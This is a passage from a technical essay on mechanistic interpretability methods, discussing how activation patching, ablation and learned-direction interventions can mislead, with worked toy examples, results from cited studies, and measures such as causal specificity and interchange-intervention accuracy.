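The patch does not raise the logit for Paris relative to Berlin, so comparing the donor class with a distractor gives zero. This is correct in that the patch transferred no information about the city, but it may still have carried over the donor run's low confidence. The recovered logit difference between Paris and Rome rises to 0.25, which could be misread as the transfer of a quarter of the information about the city.

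A donor prompt on which the network is just as confident, such as the Eiffel Tower prompt, might produce no change. A suitable test would use donors that differ in confidence and measure the entropy of the output. Ablating a neuron that lowers confidence makes the leading answer more probable, the opposite of what one would expect from damage.

To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their mean activations, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its scaling held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scaling fixed, sometimes only a small fraction of the normal effect.

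*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account with models retrained to work without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating three of these neurons lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's logit according to how common the word is. These could cause a false positive in a donor test. If "Paris" is more common than "Berlin" in the training text, a patch that strengthens the preference for common words would favour "Paris" whatever the donor's city was. Patching from Berlin donors as well would reveal this, as it does for any other default answer.

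### Erasing, pushing and copying

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used three interventions on the same model and got three apparently different results. They asked language models yes-or-no questions about short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the story with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

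To find out whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses the information that the probe reads, Ding and Zhang first erased a direction from its activity in layer 27. They used 30 pairs of questions that agreed with common sense. One question in each pair asked whether *A* causes *B*, and the other whether *B* causes *A*. If *p*(*x*) is the model's output on one question and *p*(*x*′) its output on the reversed question, their measure was

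paired-input KL = average over pairs of KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*′))

Erasing the direction lowered this KL by 96.3%. Erasing a similar direction found with nonsense questions lowered it by 31.7%, and erasing a random direction had almost no effect. The difference between the model's responses to the two questions therefore depends heavily on the first direction.

Paired-input KL, like other measures of size, cannot show which answer the direction favours. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on the other. The KL falls to zero whether both probabilities become 0.5 or 0.9.

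Erasure also mostly removed a value that the questions share. Before it was set to zero, the activity along this direction averaged 26.3 on commonsense questions, with a standard deviation of 3.8. Setting it to its average instead would show how much of the 96.3% depended on the variation between questions.

#### Pushing along the direction

Ding and Zhang next tried to change the model's answers by moving its activity along the same direction. On 80 questions that contradicted common sense, they set this activity to its average for commonsense questions, then to two standard deviations above that average. Accuracy was 51% and 49%, compared with 50% without the intervention. With so few questions, the test could have missed a change of up to about ten points.

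The first push was also very small. The averages for the two kinds of question differed by only 2.2, about half a standard deviation. More importantly, the correct answer is "yes" for some questions of each kind and "no" for others, so neither average predicts a particular answer. Giving each question the value from its own reversed version would have been a better test of a directional effect.

#### Copying the whole state

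Finally, Ding and Zhang replaced all of the model's layer 27 activity at the last token. They did this for 42 questions that contradicted common sense and that the model had answered wrongly, using activity from commonsense questions it had answered correctly.

| Replacement in layer 27 | Recipients answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own state | 0 of 42 |
| State from a matched commonsense donor | 24 of 42 |
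| State from a random other question | 13 of 42 |
| Recipient's state plus the average donor–recipient difference | 8 of 42 |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the full state contains enough information to correct more than half of the wrong answers. However, layer 27 is the model's last layer, followed only by the final rescaling and the conversion to logits. Both depend entirely on the replaced state, so the patched run must always give the donor's answer.

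The figure of 24 out of 42 is only the number of times the donor's answer happened to be right for the recipient. Ding and Zhang matched most donors by the story's causal structure, but not by whether the donor's answer was the opposite of the recipient's wrong one. The 13 successes with random donors likewise reflect the answers to the donors' questions. Copying at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the remaining layers could still use the recipient's story and the model would no longer be guaranteed to give the donor's answer.

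## Directional effects that the intervention itself creates

A patch can push the output precisely towards the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary prompts. Distractor classes and donor controls can miss this, because the effect is directional and does depend on the right feature of the donor. The risk is greatest when a researcher replaces only part of a component's activity, usually its value along one direction. The donor's value then combines with the rest of the recipient's activity in a way that may never occur naturally.

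If *r* is the recipient's vector, *d* the donor's, and *v* a direction of length 1, patching along *v* gives

patched vector = *r* + ((*d* − *r*) · *v*) *v*

The dot product measures how far the donor lies from the recipient along *v*, and the patch moves the recipient by that amount.

### A dormant pathway

Suppose a component's activity has only two coordinates. The first is disconnected, because it is −1 on the Colosseum prompt and 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt but no later layer uses it. The second is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts but would make the model output "Paris" if it rose to 1.

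| Part copied from the Eiffel Tower prompt | Patched activity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | Rome |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | Rome |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | Rome |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Paris |

The two prompts differ by (2, 0), whose projection onto the diagonal has length √2. Moving the recipient by that amount along the diagonal adds 1 to each coordinate, so a difference in the disconnected coordinate activates the dormant one. A donor prompt about another landmark in Rome, with the same first coordinate as the Colosseum prompt, would leave the answer unchanged, as it would if the diagonal actually encoded the city.

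Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Because the second unit is always 0, the output normally depends only on the third. Replacing the third unit's value on an input of 1 with its value on an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units instead changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

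They then looked for the same effect in the smallest GPT-2. The recipient was a prompt such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the donor had the first two names in the opposite order. The right answer to both is "Mary", but if a patch carries the position of the repeated name, the model should answer "John".

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries the position. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the predicted answers. They applied it to the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The score is the share of Mary's logit lead over John that the patch removes.

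| Patched activity in the MLP | Lead removed | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |

The MLP converts its 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity cannot affect anything later. The learned direction lies partly in those dimensions, and most of its effect disappears when that part is removed.

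Before the patch, the MLP's contribution to the signal that later heads use to choose a name differed only slightly between the two word orders. Afterward, it differed strongly in the opposite direction. This reversal suggests a directional effect, although flattening could also cause a 46.7% fall in the lead. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

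### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activity normally varies in some ways that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the copying network, where the third unit is plainly the right direction. The part of it connected to the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. The test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2 would make the right direction look illusory.

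This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1, which gives an output of 5, the full change. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result. Even with rescaling, the test cannot separate the two directions on this network, because the connected part of the diagonal direction points the same way and also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would make the two directions swap roles.

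Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, whereas a direction in the model's running vector changed about 70%. They regard the 4% result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

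The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". Such a direction can produce that one answer without representing anything about cities in general. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates.

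The original paper establishes that a successful patch along a direction does not show that the network uses that direction, and the reply establishes that a direction can't be rejected just because part of it is disconnected. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "latent causal structure", meaning something the network could do, even if it never does it on ordinary inputs. Their criticism of the test does not affect the comparison with copying all of the MLP's activity, which transfers everything the layer holds about the donor but did not move the answer towards "John" at all.

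### A unit that is silent on every natural input

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the wider problem of patched activity that differs from anything the network produces by itself. Such divergence is hard to avoid. For example, if a network's natural activity fills a circle of radius 1, combining one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found divergence in three common methods, including DAS.

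To show how it can mislead, they built a circuit with four inputs, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and three units that output zero whenever their total is negative (ReLU units). The totals are

- unit 1: 0.75*w* + 0.25*x* + 0.5*z* − 0.5
- unit 2: *x* − 0.5
- unit 3: *w* + *x* − *y* − *z*

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. The intervention takes the average class A input minus the average class B input, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each class B input.

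| Input | (*w*, *x*, *y*, *z*) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes both class B inputs to class A, as predicted. But B1 changes class only because the intervention switches on unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. B2 changes class through unit 1, which A1 also uses, so only B1's result depends on a hidden pathway.

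Grant and colleagues support their diagnosis by moving both altered inputs to the nearest mixture of natural class A inputs, after which neither counts as class A. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the average of A1 and A2, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. The class A average would therefore fail the test. B2 also fails it, even though it changed class through a unit that class A uses.

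#### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless if it doesn't change the computation that a claim is about. Changing only the disconnected coordinate in the two-dimensional example is harmless. So is an unusual value where later layers use only its sign, provided the sign stays the same. Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim. Changes that cancel out in a layer's total output don't affect a claim about that output, but they could mislead someone studying the layer's individual connections.

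Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change that appears only in other contexts. The paper demonstrates the second case by adding a class C to the circuit, with a score that depends on a separate context value. On natural inputs, C wins only when this value exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on B1, the active third unit also contributes to C, so C wins when the value exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, every time.

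One remedy for learned directions is to add a training penalty for the distance between the patched vector and a target. The target is the average of natural vectors that have the properties the patched vector should have. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activity closer to natural activity without reducing the share of predicted answers. In a small artificial task, training on the penalty alone cut the Wasserstein distance between patched and natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

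The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. An average of natural vectors may also be a poor target. In their circuit, for example, the target for class A would be the average that scores 0.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found a similar problem by comparing learned directions with whole states. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed a short film review with a word such as "great" or "terrible". They patched the last vector before the output, using donors with the opposite sentiment, and measured the log-odds of the donor's answer against the recipient's. Patching along a direction learned with DAS moved the log-odds 2.98 times as far as patching the whole vector.

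A part can exceed the whole if the rest of the vector pushes the other way. Let Δ be the donor's vector minus the recipient's, and let *g* be the gradient, which shows how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. For small changes,

- effect of copying the whole vector = *g* · Δ
- effect of copying along *v* = (*g* · *v*)(*v* · Δ)

The effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole vector. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). Copying the whole vector has an effect of 1. Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and *g* has an effect of 1.207, and copying along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole vector because copying along it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts, and copying along the perpendicular direction would undo that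 change.

If all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change between prompts, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3. At 90°, copying the whole vector has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still has one. This case is the dormant pathway from the two-dimensional example.

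DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the donor's answer. Across 14 models, the median effect of the learned directions at the last vector ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, penalising any difference from the whole vector's effect. This brought the typical effect within 3% of the whole vector's, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

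#### Why the whole state is the ceiling

Copying the whole state involves no search, so no training objective can inflate its effect. When the copied state is the last vector, as in Ding and Zhang's last-layer patches, the patched output must equal the donor's, so the effect is exactly the natural difference between the two prompts' outputs. A direction can push the output further, but the extra movement cannot measure what the network passed on.

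Earlier in the network, the recipient's other token positions remain in place, so the ceiling at each location is the measured effect of copying the whole state there. In six models, learned directions significantly exceeded this ceiling at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, for example, copying the whole state had 0.09 times the effect of replacing the whole prompt, while the learned direction had 0.86 times. When the researchers held later attention patterns at their recipient values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09, so it had worked mostly by making later positions attend more to that word.

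This ceiling can be too low when several positions act together, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much each location added when they copied it together with one other part of the sentence. This raised the ceiling only slightly. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had a significant effect even though the whole state had none by this more generous measure.

An effect above the ceiling doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, but the excess isn't additional evidence for the direction either. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's running vector that removed 140.7% of Mary's lead, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. They had good evidence that the model uses this direction, because the heads known to compute the position write to it and removing its disconnected part barely weakened the effect.

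### Parasite features

In a dormant pathway, the two linked directions concern the same feature, and one of them never varies. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned intervention can also link two unrelated features that the network normally uses, one whose direction separates the inputs and another whose direction steers the output.

In their first, deliberately absurd example, they trained an intervention on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" led to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" led to "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. The intervention still strongly pushed the model toward the predicted verb forms, because the model has one direction that separates the genders and another that controls verb number.

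A plain direction has limited power to create such effects. If the two features lie at right angles, copying along a direction between them can move the steering value by at most half the difference between the inputs. Sutter and colleagues use a slightly more flexible method that rotates the activity and then stretches or skews two of the resulting coordinates. This can amplify a small difference enough to change the output. They prove that such a link exists whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and separate groups.

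The second example could easily fool a researcher. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 to the tens digit, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a patch transfers this difference from the second problem to the first, the answer to the first should change from 91 to 81. Copying a finished answer cannot explain the 81, because the original answers are 91 and 29. Sutter and colleagues found an intervention in Llama-3.1-8B that often produced such answers, although earlier attempts with rotations alone had failed.

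Two further results suggest that the model does not add this way. Removing the two coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although self-repair could hide some damage. The researchers could also make the presence of a carry shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

They also mapped the results of setting the two coordinates to many different values. Problems with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed only along a perpendicular direction. In the map for ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

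A parasite feature may produce activity that is natural for the network but wrong for the sentence. For example, activity along the steering direction for verb number normally differs between singular and plural subjects, so the patched activity for "man" might resemble the activity for some plural subject.

### Steering by hand and natural transfer

Like a learned direction, a single neuron can have a strong effect when researchers set its value by hand, yet carry little of the natural difference between prompts. Huang and Liu tested both properties in three Qwen3 models that had to pick a number from 1 to 40. Setting one selected neuron to zero made the models pick "17" far more often.

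| Model | Replies of "17" before | Replies of "17" after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 95% |

These prompts had new wordings, and zeroing any of 100 random neurons hardly changed the probability of 17. The selected neuron's effect was therefore large, specific and repeatable.

Huang and Liu then set the neuron to values it had taken on real prompts. Some prompts simply asked for a number and others asked for a uniformly random choice. Without any intervention, this difference moved 65% to 71% of the probability between answers. They swapped the neuron's value between the two kinds of prompt and measured JS progress, which is 1 when the patched output matches the donor's. It was only 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in the three models. Swaps between conversations with different earlier numbers gave 0.0007 and 0.0014 in the two models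 tested.

The typical swap between instructions barely changed the output, moving 1.1% to 1.6% of the probability. But between 7% and 13% of swaps moved more than 10% of the probability, some towards the donor's output and some away from it.

In a related comparison of instructions, swapping the whole running vector at the same layer gave JS progress of 0.42 and 0.35 in two models, while swapping only the neuron gave −0.06 and −0.04. Although the neuron can redirect the choice, it carries almost none of the difference between these instructions. That information is elsewhere in the vector.

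It may still carry information about the number range, even though it failed to transfer the instruction or the history. Huang and Liu selected it partly by comparing prompts with different ranges, and in Qwen3-4B its value typically differed by about 7 between ranges ending in 30 and ranges ending in 35.

### Checking an effect against natural activity

The number neuron shows why researchers should repeat a hand-set intervention with values from real donors. If zeroing or amplifying a component produces an answer but natural values do not, researchers have found a way to control the network without finding what makes its answers differ between those prompts. For a learned direction, however, natural values are not enough. In the two-dimensional example, the value along the diagonal came from a real donor, and only its combination with the rest of the recipient's activity was unnatural.

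Copying the whole state at the same location reveals that case, because the copy then has no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting this whole-state effect as a reference, with its uncertainty, beside every learned effect, and repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The reference is less useful for the carry, because two addition problems that differ in whether they need a carry must also differ in their digits. Copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would also transfer its digits, so it would not test the prediction of 81.

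The whole-state reference can also fail to reveal a hidden pathway. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, copying whole class A inputs over class B inputs gives scores of 0.25 and 0.5, an average of 0.375. Adding the difference in averages gives the same two scores in the opposite order, so the effects are equal in size even though one depends on unit 3. Checking which units become active shows that the two interventions differ.

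Researchers can make the same kind of comparison in larger networks by measuring how far patched vectors lie from natural ones and checking whether later components behave as they do on real inputs. The natural examples should have the property that the patch is meant to install. A vector halfway between two such examples may itself be unnatural, as class A's average shows. A vector that matches natural activity could still belong to the wrong kind of input, as with parasite features, so this check works best alongside a test of whether the network's ordinary answers depend on the proposed feature.

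## What the measures say about a component's role

On the standard philosophical account of causation, disruptive and directional effects are equally good evidence that a component is a cause of the output. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this account to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. The flattening patch and the transfer patch both meet this condition, so we need a further distinction to describe how they differ.

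### Permissive and instructive causes

In 1924, the embryologists Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a developing salamander, which then grew a second head. Further experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already make a head and that the transplanted cells, called the "organizer", only triggered them to do so. Biologists had at first assumed that the organizer sent out instructions for making a head.

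Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses the organizer to explain two kinds of cause. A permissive cause allows an outcome without specifying it, while an instructive cause determines which outcome occurs. The organizer turned out to be permissive, so something else had to determine the outcome.

The transplant produced a second head, a very particular result that biologists wrongly thought the transplanted cells had specified. A researcher might misread a patch in a similar way, by mistaking a default answer for a transfer. Yavuz's capital-city neurons are also permissive, because the answer depends on their nearly constant signal but the signal does not select it. The route that carries the digit position in *Represented Is Not Computed* is instructive, because changing the position changes the digit.

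The philosopher James Woodward suggested in 2010 that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. In his example, a radio's on-off switch determines whether any station plays, and its tuning dial determines which one.

### Specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, measure this kind of control as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. It is the average amount that knowing the intervention reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If *c* is the donor class and *e* is the patched run's answer, then

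specificity = Σ *p*(*c*) *p*(*e* | *c*) log₂(*p*(*e* | *c*) / *p*(*e*))

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of donors in class *c*, *p*(*e* | *c*) is how often those donors produce answer *e*, and *p*(*e*) is how often *e* appears across all patched runs. The sum covers every combination of donor class and answer.

Suppose the recipient's answer is always Rome, and the answer is Paris for half of the donors and Berlin for the other half. The figures in brackets are the probabilities of Rome, Paris and Berlin.

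| Patch | Output with Paris donors | Output with Berlin donors | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect transfer | Always Paris | Always Berlin | 1 bit |
| Partial transfer | (0.34, 0.56, 0.10) | (0.34, 0.10, 0.56) | 0.26 bits |
| Flattening | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 bits |
| Collapse onto Berlin | Always Berlin | Always Berlin | 0 bits |
| Reversed transfer | Always Berlin | Always Paris | 1 bit |

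With perfect transfer, Paris appears in all runs with Paris donors but in only half of runs overall, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The same holds for Berlin, so the average is 1 bit. With flattening or collapse, the donor makes no difference, so every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. A default answer therefore scores zero, as it does in a donor-by-output table.

Specificity measures whether the donor controls the answer, but not whether it does so as predicted. In the last row, the component always produces the wrong one of the two cities, so it controls the output completely but contradicts the prediction. Researchers therefore also have to check the donor-match rate.

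Specificity also depends on what the rest of the system is doing. Calcott calculates that a dial with eight stations has 3 bits of specificity when the radio is on and 0 when it is off. If the radio is on half the time, the average is 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the switch. Similarly, a component that carries a landmark could determine the answer to "The Colosseum is in the city of" but have no influence on the answer to a prompt that doesn't use the landmark.

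### The choice of donors

One objection is that researchers can change the score by changing the donors. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that specificity is well defined only with a probability distribution over the cause's values. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) likewise requires the researcher to state how often each intervention occurs.

Perfect transfer by the same component scores 1 bit with equal numbers of Paris and Berlin donors, 0.47 bits if 90% of the donors have the answer Paris, and 3 bits with eight equally frequent cities. Dividing by the highest score that the donor mix allows would give 1 each time, but the result would still depend on the choice of donors. If a component carries only the country, for example, French and German donors would produce different outputs and a positive score, but Paris and Lyon donors would produce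 the same output and a score of 0.

Whether specificity is above 0 is less arbitrary than its exact value, because if two donor classes lead to different outputs, the score is positive for every mix that includes both. But a score of 0 shows only that the component does not distinguish between the donors the researcher tried.

Small samples also inflate the score, because chance makes the outputs differ slightly between donor classes. With 50 patched runs, two donor classes and three possible answers, a component that carries no information about the donor class will score about 0.03 bits on average. Shuffling the donor labels and recomputing the score shows how high it could get by chance.

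### When a switch scores as well as a dial

Calcott rejects Woodward's suggestion that a cause is permissive because its specificity is low. To argue this, Calcott imagines a box in which a ball enters through one of two slots, falls past a set of pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots stand for the presence or absence of a chemical trigger, and the pins stand for the genes.

One arrangement of pins guides the ball from each of two slots into a different bucket. The choice of slot then has 1 bit of specificity, the maximum for a two-state cause. Calcott still counts the slot as permissive because it only triggers a response that the pins have already set up. The pins are the instructive cause because they determine which bucket each slot leads to. In a simulation of 3,306,664 arrangements, the pins had about 8.2 bits of specificity for the mapping from slots to buckets, but only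 0.26 bits for the bucket where the ball landed.

A score of 1 bit with two donor classes could mean either that the component carries the city or that it only switches between two answers that later layers supply. Using more classes helps to distinguish these cases. With eight equally frequent cities, a two-state switch can score at most 1 bit, while a component that carries the city can score 3 bits.

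The network's weights stay fixed during a run and determine what each activation leads to. A component that perfectly transfers "Eiffel Tower" specifies the landmark, but the network produces "Paris" only because later layers link that landmark to the city.

The distinction between permissive and instructive causes remains disputed. In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat objects that Calcott relies on only one aspect of Woodward's idea. Bourrat adds a second kind of specificity, which is highest when each cause has a single effect and each effect has a single cause. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott replies that a cause can have one kind without the other and that combining them causes confusion. For example, DNA offers fine control over gene products, but several sequences can give the same product. A component that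 carries landmarks would be similar, because the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre both lead to Paris.

### Necessity, sufficiency and indirect effects

Researchers often describe intervention results in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the network cannot give its usual answer without the component's normal activity. Patching tests whether a component is sufficient, meaning that giving it the donor's activity is enough to produce the donor's answer while the rest of the network processes the recipient.

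Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on the experiment. A component may be unnecessary only because a backup component replaces it, and it is sufficient only in combination with the layers that use its activity.

In mediation analysis, the change in score from patching one component is its indirect effect, and the change from replacing the whole prompt is the total effect. The recovered fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

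The recovered fractions for different sites can sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility for the effect. If information about the landmark passes through three layers in turn, patching any one of them might recover the full effect, and the three fractions would then sum to 3. A recovered fraction of 1 therefore does not show that a site is the only one that carries the information.

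### Relevance and role

Neuroscientists have long had to distinguish whether a brain region matters from what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. In their main example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so its immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself contributes.

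Most ablations of neural networks resemble the sudden silencing. The later layers learned to work with the component's signal, and the researcher removes it without training them further. Self-repair can compensate within a single run, but the network does not relearn the task as the finch might.

Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then working out what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. For example, patching a component from the Eiffel Tower prompt into "The Colosseum is made mostly of" could show whether the component carries the landmark or only the city. The patch should make "iron" more likely only if the component carries the landmark.

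Even a clean result would describe only part of a component's role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes what causes a component to activate from what happens afterwards, and recommends describing both. Patching directly tests what happens after the component activates. Varying the donor inputs shows which differences between inputs the component responds to, but not how earlier layers calculated its value.

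Showing how several sites work together requires further interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neural activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and help to restore the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown.

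### Testing a complete causal model

Interchange-intervention accuracy is a stronger test than a single directional effect because it compares the network with an explicit algorithm across many pairs of inputs. The researcher specifies the algorithm's variables and matches each one to a part of the network. For each patch to the network, the corresponding change is made in the algorithm, and the algorithm's output is the predicted answer. The accuracy is the share of patches for which the network gives the predicted answer. If donor and recipient are always the same input, this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

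Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Triangle, triangle: match | Triangle, square: no match | False |
| Donor | Square, triangle: no match | Triangle, triangle: match | False |
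| Recipient with the donor's result for the first pair | No match | No match | True |

Both original answers are "false", so the predicted "true" could not come from copying the donor's answer or leaving the recipient's unchanged. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. Three shapes give 81 inputs and 6,561 donor-recipient pairs, and the network's answer matched the algorithm's for every pair. The answers also matched when each result came from a different donor.

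When the network matches the algorithm in this way, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that responds the same way to corresponding interventions. They also define approximate abstraction for imperfect matches, and interchange-intervention accuracy is one measure of it.

However, the accuracy must be compared with a baseline. In the shapes task, two random inputs agree on whether their first pairs match 5/9 of the time, so a patch that does nothing would score 56%. Patching a component that carries the donor's final answer would also score 56%, because that answer is right whenever the second pairs agree. An accuracy of 56% would therefore be no evidence for the algorithm. The most informative cases are the ones where the competing explanations predict different answers.

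Even perfect accuracy supports the algorithm only at the level of detail the algorithm specifies. The hand-built network compares two shapes by subtracting their numerical codes. A network that looked up each of the nine possible pairs in a table would score the same, because the algorithm specifies only the result of the comparison. Testing how the network obtains that result would require a more detailed algorithm and patches to the intermediate steps.

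### Sampling and selection

Large language models have far too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers have to estimate these accuracies from samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If every score lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, the sample average is within

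√(log(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 200 patches and 95% confidence, this margin is 9.6 percentage points. About 740 patches are necessary to reduce it to 5 points.

Repeated checking invalidates this guarantee. A researcher who looks at the result after every hundred patches, and stops when it looks good, has many chances to stop on a lucky fluctuation. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version has a margin of 7 points after 2,000 tests, compared with 3 points for a sample size fixed in advance. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary had a margin of about half a point in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2.

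Testing many components also makes false positives likely. If all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 are useless and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about seven will pass. A researcher can divide the permitted error rate by 144, which widens the 200-patch margin from 9.6 to 14.7 points, or test the selected heads on new prompts, as Huang did with the copying heads.

Researchers may also concentrate on donors that seem to cause failures. Suppose a patch succeeds with 90% of Paris donors and 50% of Berlin donors, so its success rate is 70% when the two are equally common. If the researcher draws Berlin donors 80% of the time, the plain average falls to 58%. Giving each Paris result a weight of 2.5 and each Berlin result a weight of 0.625 brings the average back to 70%. Asiaee's method uses such weights, so researchers can look for failures and still estimate the success rate for the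 original mix of donors.

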